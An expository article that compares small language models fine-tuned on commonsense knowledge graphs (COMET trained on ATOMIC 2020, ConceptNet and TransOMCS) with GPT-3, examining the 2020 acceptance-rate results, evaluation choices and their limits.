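# Scale and Curated Knowledge: Large Language Models Compared with Small Models Trained on Commonsense Graphs

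## Commonsense graphs, language models and the question between them

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows but rarely states, such as that bread contains wheat, that a nap restores energy, and that a person with a cat allergy will hesitate before adopting a cat. Supplying it to computer programs is one of the older problems in artificial intelligence, and researchers have taken two approaches. The older one is to have people write the knowledge down in a commonsense graph, a collection of short statements about everyday life that a program can look up. The newer one is to train a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict words, on a great quantity of ordinary text, expecting it to pick up common sense along with grammar. Researchers can also combine the two by training a language model on the statements in a graph. In 2020 a fairly small model trained this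 way completed everyday statements more plausibly than GPT-3, an OpenAI model with about 430 times as many parameters. The result left open whether GPT-3 lacked the knowledge or merely failed to produce it when asked.

### Tuples and graphs

A commonsense graph is made up of tuples, each a statement with a head, a relation and a tail. In (bread, MadeUpOf, wheat), the head is "bread", the tail is "wheat", and the relation, drawn from a short fixed list, is how they are connected. The tuple (take a nap, Causes, have energy) links an action to its result, and (PersonX adopts a cat, HinderedBy, PersonX is allergic to cats) links a plan to an obstacle, with "PersonX" standing for anybody. Heads and tails are ordinary phrases, whereas entries in encyclopaedic databases stand for particular people, places and works. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *COMET* that common sense does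 not fit neatly into a scheme that joins two defined entities by a known relation. Nobody could list in advance all the entities such a scheme would need, "have energy" among them.

The best-known graph, ConceptNet, grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that gathered statements of basic knowledge from crowds online. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, counted over 21 million links between more than 8 million words and phrases in many languages, with 36 core relations. That figure overstates how much common sense the graph contains, because some 18.1 million of the links come from the dictionary Wiktionary, and many of them record only that one word is a form or a translation of another. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, found that 90% of the 3.4 million English tuples in a later version were lexical or taxonomic, such as (mango, IsA,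 fruit). Zhang, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *TransOMCS*, put the crowdsourced core at only about 600,000 tuples.

ATOMIC, by contrast, covers events and the people in them. In *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) took 24,313 common event phrases, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", from stories, books and other text. They paid crowdworkers to write answers in their own words for nine if-then relations, including what PersonX probably intended, what had to happen first and how others would feel. For the compliment, workers answered that PersonX wanted to be nice and that PersonY would feel flattered. Up to three workers gave up to four answers each for every event and relation, producing 877,108 tuples. Other workers checked a random subset and judged 86.2% of its answers valid. Hwang and colleagues found only about one in a thousand of ATOMIC's tuples in ConceptNet's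 commonsense portion.

TransOMCS was an attempt to avoid writing tuples by hand, which is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues started from 207,407 ConceptNet tuples and searched for their words in 37.9 million grammatically parsed fragments of text. When a fragment contained both the head and the tail of a tuple, their program recorded the grammatical pattern that connected them. It then applied the best-scoring patterns to the entire collection to extract tuples, which a classifier trained on human judgments ranked. This produced 18.48 million tuples. Their raters found 56% of a sample plausible, compared with 87% of a sample from the top-ranked 1%.

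Hwang and colleagues had a single pool of raters judge all three graphs and measured each graph's acceptance rate, the share of statements rated always, often, sometimes or likely true. It was 88.6% for ConceptNet's commonsense portion, 88.5% for ATOMIC and 41.7% for TransOMCS. Even the top 1% of TransOMCS reached only 65.3%, although a tuple now needed the votes of two raters in three, rather than the four in five required by the original test. Automatic extraction had produced a larger but less accurate graph. Hwang and colleagues conceded, however, that no graph built by hand will ever cover every situation a program might encounter. They still built another, ATOMIC 2020, with 1.33 million tuples and 23 relations, and intended it largely as training material for language models.

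### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model computes a probability for each word that might come next in a text, or that might fill a gap in it. The numbers that determine this computation are called parameters, or weights, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Pretraining sets the weights by hiding words in an enormous body of text, having the model predict them, and adjusting the weights slightly after each prediction to make the true word more probable. For a model that processes text from left to right, the probability of a passage w₁, w₂, …, w_N is the product of the terms p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}), the probability of each word given all the words before it, and pretraining raises this product across the whole body of text. No one has to label the text. If people on the web often mention their allergies when discussing getting a cat, some trace of that pattern can end up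 in the weights.

Retrieving the knowledge is a separate problem. Suppose the tail of the cat tuple is missing, and the model must supply it from the head "PersonX adopts a cat" and the relation HinderedBy.

Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights by training it further on a chosen set of examples. Here the examples are other tuples from the graph, and the training raises the probability the model assigns to each tail given its head and relation. Given the head "PersonX adopts a cat" and the relation HinderedBy, the fine-tuned model responds with an obstacle, even if no training tuple mentioned adopting a cat. A model trained this way is called a knowledge model, and COMET, developed by Bosselut and colleagues, is the method for making one.

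Prompting does not change the model's weights. In zero-shot prompting, the experimenter rewrites the incomplete tuple as the start of an English sentence, such as "PersonX wants to adopt a cat, but this can be hindered by", and the model completes it. In few-shot prompting, the prompt begins with completed examples, such as other plans with their obstacles, and the model continues the series. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples.

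A comparison between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one is therefore uneven, for two reasons that Brown and colleagues pointed out. Zero-shot prompts can be unfairly hard because the task may be unclear. For example, even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash would not know exactly what to put in it. A model that continues the cat prompt with an anecdote about a shelter may have missed the expected format rather than lacked the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuned models can also exploit patterns specific to a narrow set of examples, so their benchmark scores may exaggerate what they can do. Both distortions favour a small fine-tuned model over a large prompted one.

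### Knowledge bases or reporting bias

Around 2019, one view was that language models could already serve as knowledge bases. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) converted tuples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly without fine-tuning. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of a set of facts from the database Wikidata. Conventional extraction software reached 33.8%, but it was given sentences chosen because they stated the facts, and generous help in matching names. With the language model, nobody had to design a scheme of relations or label data, and users could ask about any relation.

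On ConceptNet the same model scored 19.2%, which is weaker evidence of poor common sense than it appears. A program that always guessed the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0% on the Wikidata facts but only 4.8% on ConceptNet, so BERT-large beat this baseline by a wider margin on ConceptNet. The scoring was also harsh for this type of knowledge, because it marked as wrong some answers that most people would accept. For "A pond is for ___", the model's first choice was "swimming" and the expected word was "fish". For "Time is ___", it chose "short" instead of "finite".

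Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that their scores could also overstate what a model knows, because a model can predict the right word merely because that word often appeared with the subject in its training text. They still regarded the scores as a lower bound, since a different wording of the question might have drawn a correct answer. This dependence on wording has remained a problem for the view of language models as knowledge bases. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites findings that models answer paraphrases of the same question inconsistently, and that models trained on "A is B" fail to infer the reverse.

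The second piece of evidence for this view was that larger models answered more questions correctly. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, fine-tuned T5 to answer questions without consulting documents, so the answers had to come from its weights. On TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz websites, the version with 220 million parameters scored 29.1% and the version with 11 billion scored 50.1%. Extra pretraining on sentences with names and dates hidden raised the larger version's score to 60.5%. These gains give some reason to simply wait for bigger models, but Roberts and colleagues cautioned that their tests measured mostly trivia and that nothing in pretraining guarantees that a model learns any given fact.

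The opposing view began with what people leave out when they write. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called the discrepancy between reality and its description in text "reporting bias". Their program extracted the fact that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the fact that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. In roughly a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. They traced the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. Writers mention that a pencil is blue, but call a yellow one just a pencil. They also focus on what is interesting, which is why murder is mentioned more often than breathing. Some knowledge, such as the fact that solid objects tend to persist, may hardly ever be written down.

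Sap and colleagues gave this as their reason for paying crowdworkers instead of mining text. Hwang and colleagues applied the argument to language models. In their view, the models did best on tuples that resemble plain written assertions, like the one about the mango, and poorly on knowledge that writers leave implied.

It is unclear how far the argument applies to language models, partly because of a point Gordon and Van Durme made. They listed several ways in which text can imply things it does not state. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that the glass was expected to break. Software that collects explicit statements skips such sentences. A language model has to predict every word of them, including the "but", so it has at least the opportunity to learn the expectation. Reporting bias makes commonsense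 knowledge scarcer in text and distorts its frequencies, but this does not mean the knowledge is absent.

### What it means for a model to have a fact

Both camps made claims about what models know, but they often measured different things. Many commonsense benchmarks ask a model to choose among ready-made answers. For a commonsense graph, declarative knowledge means the ability to produce the statement itself. A model may choose well without this ability, because the wrong options often differ from the right one in style or wording. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2021) controlled for such surface cues and concluded that neither greater size nor few-shot prompting was enough for the models of that time to reach human-level performance.

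The kind of knowledge being tested also matters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The only correct answer is Oasis, and a model without that fact can only guess. The cat tuple, by contrast, is a plausible generality. Its tail could equally well be a landlord's ban or the lack of a nearby pet shop, and none of the three holds in every case. Hwang and colleagues deliberately favoured such generalities and removed geographical facts like (shenzhen, AtLocation, china). A model can often infer a generality from related ones, so high scores on commonsense questions and on quiz questions are evidence of different abilities.

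Then there is the difference between encoding and expressing. A model encodes a fact if its weights hold it, and expresses the fact if it produces it when asked. Hwang and colleagues admitted that their own verdict on whether pretrained models encode common sense was mixed, and that it depended on what one takes "encode" to mean. Later researchers supplied stricter definitions, though for facts about named entities. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and apply some method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge of the question is then

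K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, while an internal score may use its intermediate computations. If the average K over many facts is clearly higher for some internal score than for every external one, the model encodes more knowledge than it expresses.

Calderon and colleagues use only observable behaviour. By their definition, a model encodes a fact if more than half of its gradable responses are correct in at least one of two tasks that restore the passage around the fact in its original source. It knows the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions, which vary the phrasing and swap the roles of subject and answer. An answer that the internal computations rank first, but that the model never generates, counts as encoded under the internal definition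 but not under the behavioural one. Neither definition transfers easily to common sense. The internal definition requires sorting answers into right and wrong, which is hard for a question with endless possible answers, such as what might stop someone from adopting a cat. The behavioural definition requires a source passage, which may not exist for the most obvious knowledge.

Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that a model holds a fact, that it can state the fact when asked, and that it does so reliably however the question is worded. An acceptance rate obtained with a single prompt directly measures whether the model can state facts when asked. A model with a low rate may still hold the facts, and one with a high rate may fail when the questions are reworded. With these claims separated, experiments can address the disagreement of 2019 and 2020 by testing at what model size,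 with what prompting and for which kinds of knowledge pretraining makes a curated graph unnecessary.

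## How a small model is trained on a commonsense graph

Training a language model on a commonsense graph is much like pretraining, except that the model trains on tuples instead of ordinary text and only its predictions of the tail count toward the loss. Bosselut and colleagues introduced this method, COMET, in 2019. A year later, Hwang and colleagues applied it to a new graph and produced the 406-million-parameter model that outscored GPT-3.

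### From a tuple to a trained model

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a tuple must first become a sequence. Bosselut and colleagues joined the head, the relation and the tail in that order. For GPT-2 XL, Hwang and colleagues added one marker where the tail starts and another where it ends. In this format, the tuple (take a nap, Causes, have energy) becomes "take a nap", the relation, the start marker, "have energy" and the end marker.

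The training program then measures how badly the model predicts the tail. This measure, the loss, is the negative log-likelihood of the tail's tokens given the head and the relation:

L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | head, relation, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the tail. The head and the relation appear only as conditions, so the loss penalizes the model for failing to predict the result of somebody taking a nap, but not for failing to predict the nap itself.

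Suppose the untrained model gives "have" a probability of 0.10 as the first word of the tail, and "energy" a probability of 0.02 after "have". Ignoring the end marker, the loss is −ln 0.10 − ln 0.02, or about 6.2. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If training eventually raises the two probabilities to 0.40 and 0.25, the loss falls to about 2.3 and the probability of the whole tail rises from 0.2% to 10%. Because the model uses the same weights for every tuple, the adjustments also change what it predicts for related heads, such as "go to bed early".

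A graph often has several tails for the same head and relation, and each tail becomes a separate training example. The model cannot give all of them a probability near 1, so the loss is lowest when it divides its probability among them in proportion to how often they occur. Training therefore produces a ranking of likely answers rather than a single answer.

A user queries the finished model by supplying a head and a relation. In greedy decoding, the model adds the most probable token at each step until it reaches the end marker. For the head "PersonX accepts PersonY's apology" and the relation HinderedBy, the model that Hwang and colleagues trained produced "PersonX is too angry". The human answer was that PersonY has not apologized. Beam search, the main alternative, extends several partial tails at once and returns a list of answers.

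The format of the input seems to matter little after long training. Bosselut and colleagues tried giving the model each ConceptNet relation as an English phrase, such as "is a", and as a new token with no prior meaning. Raters approved 91.7% of the answers with phrases and 92.1% with tokens. Format matters more when training is short. Pouramini and Afsharizadeh (2026) found this in *The Maskability Index* with samples of five tuples per relation. They had the language model T5 either continue a sentence or fill a marked gap in it. The gap format improved the average rank of the correct words by 48% for the relation that describes how others see PersonX, but worsened it by 66% for PersonX's intentions.

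### The first COMET models

Bosselut and colleagues started from GPT, the 12-layer predecessor of GPT-2, and trained it separately on 710,000 tuples from ATOMIC and 100,000 from ConceptNet. Five raters judged each answer. With greedy decoding, 77.5% of their judgments were favourable on ATOMIC and 91.7% on ConceptNet. Human-written answers in ATOMIC scored 86.2%.

The score fell to 56.5% when raters judged a longer list of ten answers to each ATOMIC question. Part of the drop is an artefact, because the right answer to many questions about how an event affects other people is "none", which can appear only once in a list of ten. Sap and colleagues' best model, an older type of neural network, had scored 47.9% on the same test.

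To measure what pretraining contributed, Bosselut and colleagues also trained networks of the same design from random weights. Without pretraining, the score for ten answers on ATOMIC dropped from 56.5% to 49.5%, and the score for single answers on ConceptNet dropped from 91.7% to 83.5%. The only training tuple about mangoes was (mango, UsedFor, salsa). For (mango, IsA, ?), the pretrained model produced "fruit" and the model without pretraining produced "spice", a reasonable guess from that tuple alone. On automatic measures, the network without pretraining needed the whole ATOMIC training set to do about as well as the pretrained one did with a tenth of it.

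The ConceptNet score is less impressive than it looks, because the test set consisted of the 1,200 tuples with the highest confidence scores in the graph, and such tuples tend to have near-duplicates among the training tuples. A model trained on (egg, IsA, type of food), for example, needs little common sense to produce (egg, IsA, food). In *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) had already manually checked a test set chosen the same way. They found that 65% of its tuples were minor rewordings of a training tuple with the same relation, and another 22% were minor rewordings of one with a different relation.

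Jastrzębski and colleagues also built a deliberately crude classifier for telling true tuples from false ones. It compared the head with the relation and the tail with the relation, but never the head with the tail. It still scored 0.79 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, against 0.89 for the best earlier model. The scores fell to 0.57 and 0.72 on the one-third of test tuples least similar to the training data. A model can therefore have a high average score on such a test and still do much worse on tuples unlike those it was trained on.

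Zhang and colleagues tested COMET on prompts that paired random concepts with random relations. Their raters found 47% of its answers plausible, compared with 90% on the original ConceptNet prompts. This drop overstates COMET's difficulty with unfamiliar prompts, since many random pairs have no sensible completion. In their paper on *kogito*, a toolkit for running knowledge models, Ismayilzada and Bosselut (2022) give the example of asking what "go to mall" is used for. BERT, which was not trained on the graph, also fell from 49% to 29% on the random prompts, so a good part of COMET's decline probably comes from the prompts.

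### Building ATOMIC 2020

Hwang and colleagues reasoned that a graph for training language models should focus on knowledge that those models do not already express. Their graph, ATOMIC 2020, has three groups of relations.

| Group | Relations | Tuples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 9 | 923,657 | (PersonX runs out of steam, xWant, to get some energy) |
| Physical entities | 7 | 208,316 | (popcorn bucket, ObjectUse, hold popcorn) |
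| Events | 7 | 199,140 | (PersonX runs out of steam, isBefore, PersonX hits the showers) |

Most of the social tuples came from the original ATOMIC, and crowdworkers wrote another 34,000 by the same method. They also supplied most of the tuples in the other two groups. For HinderedBy, they wrote over 100,000 tuples by reading that PersonX wants to do something but cannot, and giving reasons. These could be personal (an allergy), situational (no pet shop nearby) or social (a landlord's ban). The instructions excluded PersonX's death as a reason because it would hinder any plan. To collect tuples about the order of events, workers turned a given event into a three-sentence story by adding what came before and after it.

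Crowdworkers wrote the 130,000 tuples about the uses of objects in two rounds. They first listed two to four things a person would need during an event, such as a popcorn bucket for eating popcorn, and said what each was for. They then thought of unusual but feasible uses, such as wearing the bucket as a hat.

A further 172,000 tuples came from ConceptNet, about 5% of its English portion. Hwang and colleagues discarded dictionary knowledge such as synonyms, taxonomic relations such as IsA, and vague relations such as RelatedTo, because they considered these easy for language models to recover. They also dropped tuples with low confidence scores. Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the remaining tuples, and at least 93% of those included without editing passed. For three relations, including CapableOf and HasProperty, workers removed invalid statements and prejudiced descriptions of people.

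Three raters judged each tuple in a random sample of 3,000 from the finished graph, and 91.3% were accepted. The rate for the original ATOMIC, 88.5%, was not significantly lower. In the finished graph, raters accepted 96.9% of the HinderedBy tuples but only 82.3% of those about the uses of objects, probably because they considered some of the creative uses far-fetched. MadeUpOf, which combined several ConceptNet relations about parts and materials, had the lowest rate, at 75.4%. Most of the accepted social tuples were "sometimes" or "likely" true rather than "always" or "often" true, as intended.

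The selection makes ATOMIC 2020 a hard test for a language model that has not been trained on a graph. GPT-2 XL, prompted with no examples, had an acceptance rate of 50.3% on heads and relations from ConceptNet and 36.6% on those from ATOMIC 2020. Results on ATOMIC 2020 therefore apply to knowledge that its makers expected language models to express badly, and common sense as a whole may be easier for these models.

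### Held-out heads

Hwang and colleagues divided the graph into 1,076,880 tuples for training, 102,024 for validation and 152,209 for testing, with no head in more than one part. If "PersonX adopts a cat" is a test head, the model has not trained on any tuples about that event's motives, obstacles or consequences. It can learn what an obstacle looks like from the training tuples, but most of its information about cats and allergies comes from pretraining. The model must combine the two to answer well, so the test measures generalization rather than recall of the graph. *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (2021), which examines training on only a few tuples, relies on the same separation of heads.

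The test heads are new, but some are similar to training heads. ATOMIC 2020 kept the split of the original ATOMIC, in which Sap and colleagues put events with the same first two content words in the same part. This keeps many close variants together, although events in different parts can still differ only in what PersonX buys or cooks. Ismayilzada and Bosselut measured a word overlap of about 80% between the training and test heads, so a typical test head is a new combination of familiar words.

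The split does not exclude familiar tails either. When the 2019 model answered questions about unseen ATOMIC events, only 9.7% of its tails were absent from the training set. Reusing a tail is often correct, since many different events leave people happy or make them want to go home. However, some of a model's accepted tails may be ones that would suit almost any event.

### Seed models and the value of pretraining

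Hwang and colleagues started with two pretrained models. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, about 40 gigabytes of text. BART-large has 406 million parameters and was trained to restore passages with missing words or shuffled sentences, using 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. They fine-tuned both for one epoch, a single pass through the training tuples. For GPT-2 XL on ATOMIC 2020, this took fewer than 34,000 weight updates, each using 32 tuples, on one graphics processor.

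After training on ATOMIC 2020, the model made from BART had an acceptance rate of 84.5% on held-out heads, compared with 72.5% for the one made from GPT-2 XL, which is almost four times as large as BART. The comparison does not show why, because BART was pretrained on a different task and on four times as much text, and Hwang and colleagues tried several training settings for it but report only one for GPT-2 XL. It does show that a seed model with more parameters does not always produce a better knowledge model.

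As a control, Hwang and colleagues trained BART on the same graph from random weights. Its acceptance rate was 54.9%, almost 30 points below that of the pretrained version. The graph alone is not enough to produce a good knowledge model, because much of the information needed for unfamiliar heads has to come from ordinary text.

The control network, trained only on tuples, still produced acceptable tails 54.9% of the time, compared with 36.6% for GPT-2 XL, which was pretrained but not trained on tuples. Some of the acceptance rate must therefore come from learning what kind of answer each relation requires and which answers are safe. The 54.9% may underestimate what the graph can contribute by itself, since a million short tuples are very little text for training 406 million parameters from scratch. In 2019, when training on the graph lasted longer, omitting pretraining lowered the score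 by only seven or eight points, although the networks and the rating method were also different.

### The accuracy of the graph and its size

Hwang and colleagues repeated the training on three other graphs, including TransOMCS, the large graph that software extracted from text. They first removed its low-confidence tuples, which left 5.4 million for training, five times as many as in ATOMIC 2020. The table gives the acceptance rate of each graph's own tuples, followed by the acceptance rate of the tails its model generated for the graph's held-out heads.

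| Graph | Training tuples | Graph's own tuples | GPT-2 XL without training on the graph | GPT-2 XL trained on the graph | BART trained on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 1,076,880 | 91.3% | 36.6% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| ATOMIC | 709,993 | 88.5% | 38.3% | 64.1% | 83.1% |
| ConceptNet | 264,791 | 88.6% | 50.3% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| TransOMCS | 5,424,478 | 41.7% | 28.7% | 26.9% | 23.8% |

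Training on the three accurate graphs raised GPT-2 XL's acceptance rate by 24 to 36 points. Training on TransOMCS lowered it slightly, and the BART model trained on that graph did even worse. Models trained on ConceptNet were far better, although it has only a twentieth as many training tuples as TransOMCS.

Training on TransOMCS worked in a technical sense. It raised GPT-2 XL's BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a generated tail resembles the one in the graph, from 0.35 to 0.68, a higher score than on any of the other graphs. But the model had learned to imitate a graph whose tuples raters mostly rejected. A model trained on any machine-built graph, including the one that GPT-3 wrote for *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), could learn the graph's errors in the same way.

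TransOMCS differs from the other graphs in its test heads as well as its accuracy. The heads came from the same extraction process, and some were probably too odd for any model to complete well. When GPT-2 XL was tested without further training, raters felt unable to judge 17.8% of its answers on TransOMCS, compared with 0.9% on ATOMIC 2020.

*Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers* (Nguyen and Razniewski, 2021) reports a better-controlled comparison. It trained COMET models on 207,210 tuples from ConceptNet and on 2 million from Ascent++, a graph that software had extracted from the web. All the models used the same 13 relations and were queried about the same 10,926 heads. Raters considered 93.6% of the ConceptNet tuples and 78.4% of the Ascent++ tuples typically true. Of the statements GPT-2 XL generated, 66.6% were typically true after training on ConceptNet and 57.2%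 after training on Ascent++. With BART, the figures were 72.6% and 69.8%, a small difference for samples of 500. Having ten times as many tuples did not make up for their lower accuracy, but the drop was much smaller than with TransOMCS, whose tuples were far worse.

Coverage also improved more with the smaller graph, ConceptNet. Nguyen and Razniewski counted how many of about 22,600 human-written statements about everyday concepts each source contained, allowing for slight differences in wording. ConceptNet contained 2.3% of them, and the output of the GPT-2 XL model trained on it contained 9.0%. Ascent++ contained 8.9%, but the output of the model trained on it contained only 6.0%. Nguyen and Razniewski suggest that a language model can add little to a graph extracted from the web, because the model's pretraining text was not fundamentally different from the graph's source text.

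The wider coverage brought more errors. The models placed locomotives at bus stops, presumably because the two often occur in similar text, and one gave a bicycle four wheels as its first choice and two as its third. *Refined Commonsense Knowledge from Large-Scale Web Contents* (2021) also reports that the BART model trained on ATOMIC 2020 gave many incorrect and repetitive answers when asked for five at a time. That model's 84.5% acceptance rate covers only one answer per question, produced by greedy decoding.

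## The 2020 comparison with GPT-3

GPT-3 was the largest pretrained language model of its time, and it could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. This made it the obvious choice for testing whether a large model could make a hand-built graph unnecessary, so Hwang and colleagues compared it with their own knowledge models on questions from ATOMIC 2020.

### Prompts and raters

Hwang and colleagues randomly drew 5,000 prompts, each a head and a relation, from the ATOMIC 2020 test set and had four models generate one tail per prompt. Two were the COMET models, made by training BART and GPT-2 XL on the graph. The other two were GPT-3, accessed through OpenAI's API, and GPT-2 XL with no training on the graph and no examples in its prompt.

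For GPT-3, the researchers turned each relation into an English phrase and placed five completed examples of the same relation before the question. They drew the examples at random from the training tuples, and did this three times because some crowdworkers' tuples contain spelling mistakes and fragments that could make a prompt less effective. In describing the procedure, they do not say whether GPT-3's score is an average over the three draws or comes from one of them.

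The paper also describes GPT-3's decoding in two incompatible ways. According to the caption of the main results table, every model used greedy decoding, but the appendix gives a temperature of 0.4 for GPT-3. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature T, a model picks a word with probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability it originally assigned. At a temperature of 0.4, three candidate words with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would instead have probabilities of about 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. Greedy decoding would always pick the first word. Over a tail of four such words, the sampled answer would match the greedy one only about half the time. The appendix is probably right, because it deals with GPT-3 specifically. Sampling may have led GPT-3 to produce fewer acceptable answers, but the paper doesn't show how many fewer.

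Three crowdworkers then read each generated tuple as a sentence, with the relation HinderedBy, for example, written as "can be hindered by". They judged how often the sentence was true, or declined to judge if the subject was too unfamiliar. The majority decided whether the tuple was accepted.

### Acceptance rates

| Model | Parameters | Tuples supplied from the graph | Accepted | Rejected | No judgment |
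|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | none | 36.6% | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 5 in each prompt | 73.0% | 24.6% | 2.5% |
| COMET from GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,076,880 in training | 72.5% | 26.6% | 0.9% |
| COMET from BART | 406 million | 1,076,880 in training | 84.5% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

COMET from BART scored 11.5 points higher than GPT-3, and raters rejected its answers only a little over half as often. Raters had accepted 91.3% of the graph's own tuples on the same scale, so the small model closed more than three-fifths of the gap between GPT-3 and the people who wrote the graph.

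That lead is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of prompts. With 5,000 answers per model, the standard error of the difference between two acceptance rates is slightly under one percentage point. The half-point difference between GPT-3 and COMET from GPT-2 XL is smaller than that error, so the two models are effectively tied.

Training on a graph helped less on ConceptNet than on ATOMIC 2020. The acceptance rate on ConceptNet rose 25 points, from 50.3% for GPT-2 XL without graph training to 75.5% for COMET from BART, compared with 48 points on ATOMIC 2020. Hwang and colleagues took this as a sign that ATOMIC 2020 covers knowledge that is harder to learn from ordinary text. They did not run GPT-3 on ConceptNet, so their results cannot show whether COMET would have beaten it there too.

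The contrast was greatest for HinderedBy, the relation for obstacles to a plan. GPT-2 XL, which had not been trained on the graph, answered 378 HinderedBy prompts, and raters found 1.3% of its answers plausible, or about five. For the BART-based COMET, the figure was 85%. Hwang and colleagues gave this result as a reason to build graphs around relations that language models handle badly.

A rate of 1.3% is too low to be a good measure of what GPT-2 XL knows about obstacles. Illness, lack of money or bad weather would hinder a great many plans, so a model that named one of them each time should have done far better. The prompt is a more likely cause of the low rate. *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (Da, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021), which shares four of its five authors with the 2020 paper, gives its template for this relation as the head followed by "is hindered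 by". For the cat tuple, this yields "PersonX adopts a cat is hindered by", which is ungrammatical. If the 2020 prompt was similar, GPT-2 XL had to continue ungrammatical text.

The relation also has little effect on the overall result. Without the 378 prompts, the acceptance rate would have been about 39.5% for GPT-2 XL and still about 84.5% for COMET from BART, a gap of 45 points instead of 48.

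### From the gap to a claim about scale

Hwang and colleagues doubted that making language models larger gives them common sense. They concluded from the comparison that accurate, explicitly stated knowledge keeps its value even when language models become extremely large. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. On the same prompts, raters accepted 11.5 points more of the answers from COMET than from GPT-3.
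2. The acceptance rate is a fair measure of how well a model supplies commonsense knowledge.
3. None of the test heads appeared in the training tuples, so COMET could not have copied its answers from the graph.
4. GPT-3 had about 430 times as many parameters, so COMET did not win by being larger.
5. COMET's advantage must therefore come from its training on an accurate graph, which also doubled the acceptance rate of GPT-2 XL.
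6. Curated knowledge thus supplies something that extreme scale had not supplied.

The arithmetic in this argument is sound, apart from a trivial inconsistency. The paper gives BART's size as 406 million parameters in one place and 440 million in another, so GPT-3 is either 431 or 398 times as large. The argument is weaker where it draws a conclusion about graphs and scale from a difference between two scores.

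### Unseen heads in a familiar style

The test heads were not in COMET's training data, but COMET had trained on a million tuples about the same kinds of event, written in the same clipped style by the same kind of crowdworkers. GPT-3 had to infer the style and the kinds of event from five examples.

Knowledge models lose some of their accuracy when events depart from that pattern. *I'm Not Mad* (2021) tested the original COMET on events that negate or contradict those in ATOMIC, and its performance dropped significantly on every type. Given the event "X is hot and humid", the model generated sensible responses, taking a shower and cooling down, but also turning on the heat and drinking hot tea. Training it on a second graph that contained such events removed these errors. Hwang and colleagues did not test GPT-3 and COMET on events from outside the graph. Such a test might have produced a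 smaller gap between the two models, or none.

### The choice of seed model

The 11.5-point lead over GPT-3 came from combining the graph with BART, not from the graph alone. The COMET model built from GPT-2 XL was trained on the same tuples but only tied with GPT-3. BART had been pretrained on four times as much text as GPT-2 XL. Hwang and colleagues also tuned BART, trying three batch sizes, three learning rates and three random seeds.

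Later results suggest that BART's result was not due to chance. Da and colleagues trained T5, with 11 billion parameters, on the full graph and obtained an acceptance rate of 86.4% with the same rating procedure. T5 is 27 times as large as BART, but its acceptance rate was less than two points higher. The tie with GPT-3 is also impressive, because training on the graph brought a model with 1.5 billion parameters level with one 117 times its size.

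The 2020 tie did not hold in a second comparison, reported in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*. On 1,000 prompts from the ATOMIC 2020 test set, COMET from GPT-2 XL had an acceptance rate of 81.5% and GPT-3 had one of 73.3%. This comparison differed from the 2020 one because it used Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, to write the GPT-3 tails, and its prompts covered only seven of the 23 relations, none of them about physical objects. Those seven may also have been easier, or the raters more lenient, since untrained GPT-2 XL scored 45.1%, up from 36.6% in 2020. Even with these differences, the results make it hard to treat the 2020 tie as a stable fact about either model.

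### Five examples and a million tuples

COMET was trained on 1,076,880 tuples, while GPT-3 was given five in each prompt, or 115 across all 23 relations. Brown and colleagues typically used more examples per prompt, between 10 and 100.

The first few examples make a large difference to GPT-3's performance. Da and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of 39.9% with no examples and 71.7% with three. Three tuples about other events contain almost no information about the event in question, so most of the 32-point improvement must come from showing GPT-3 what kind of answer to give.

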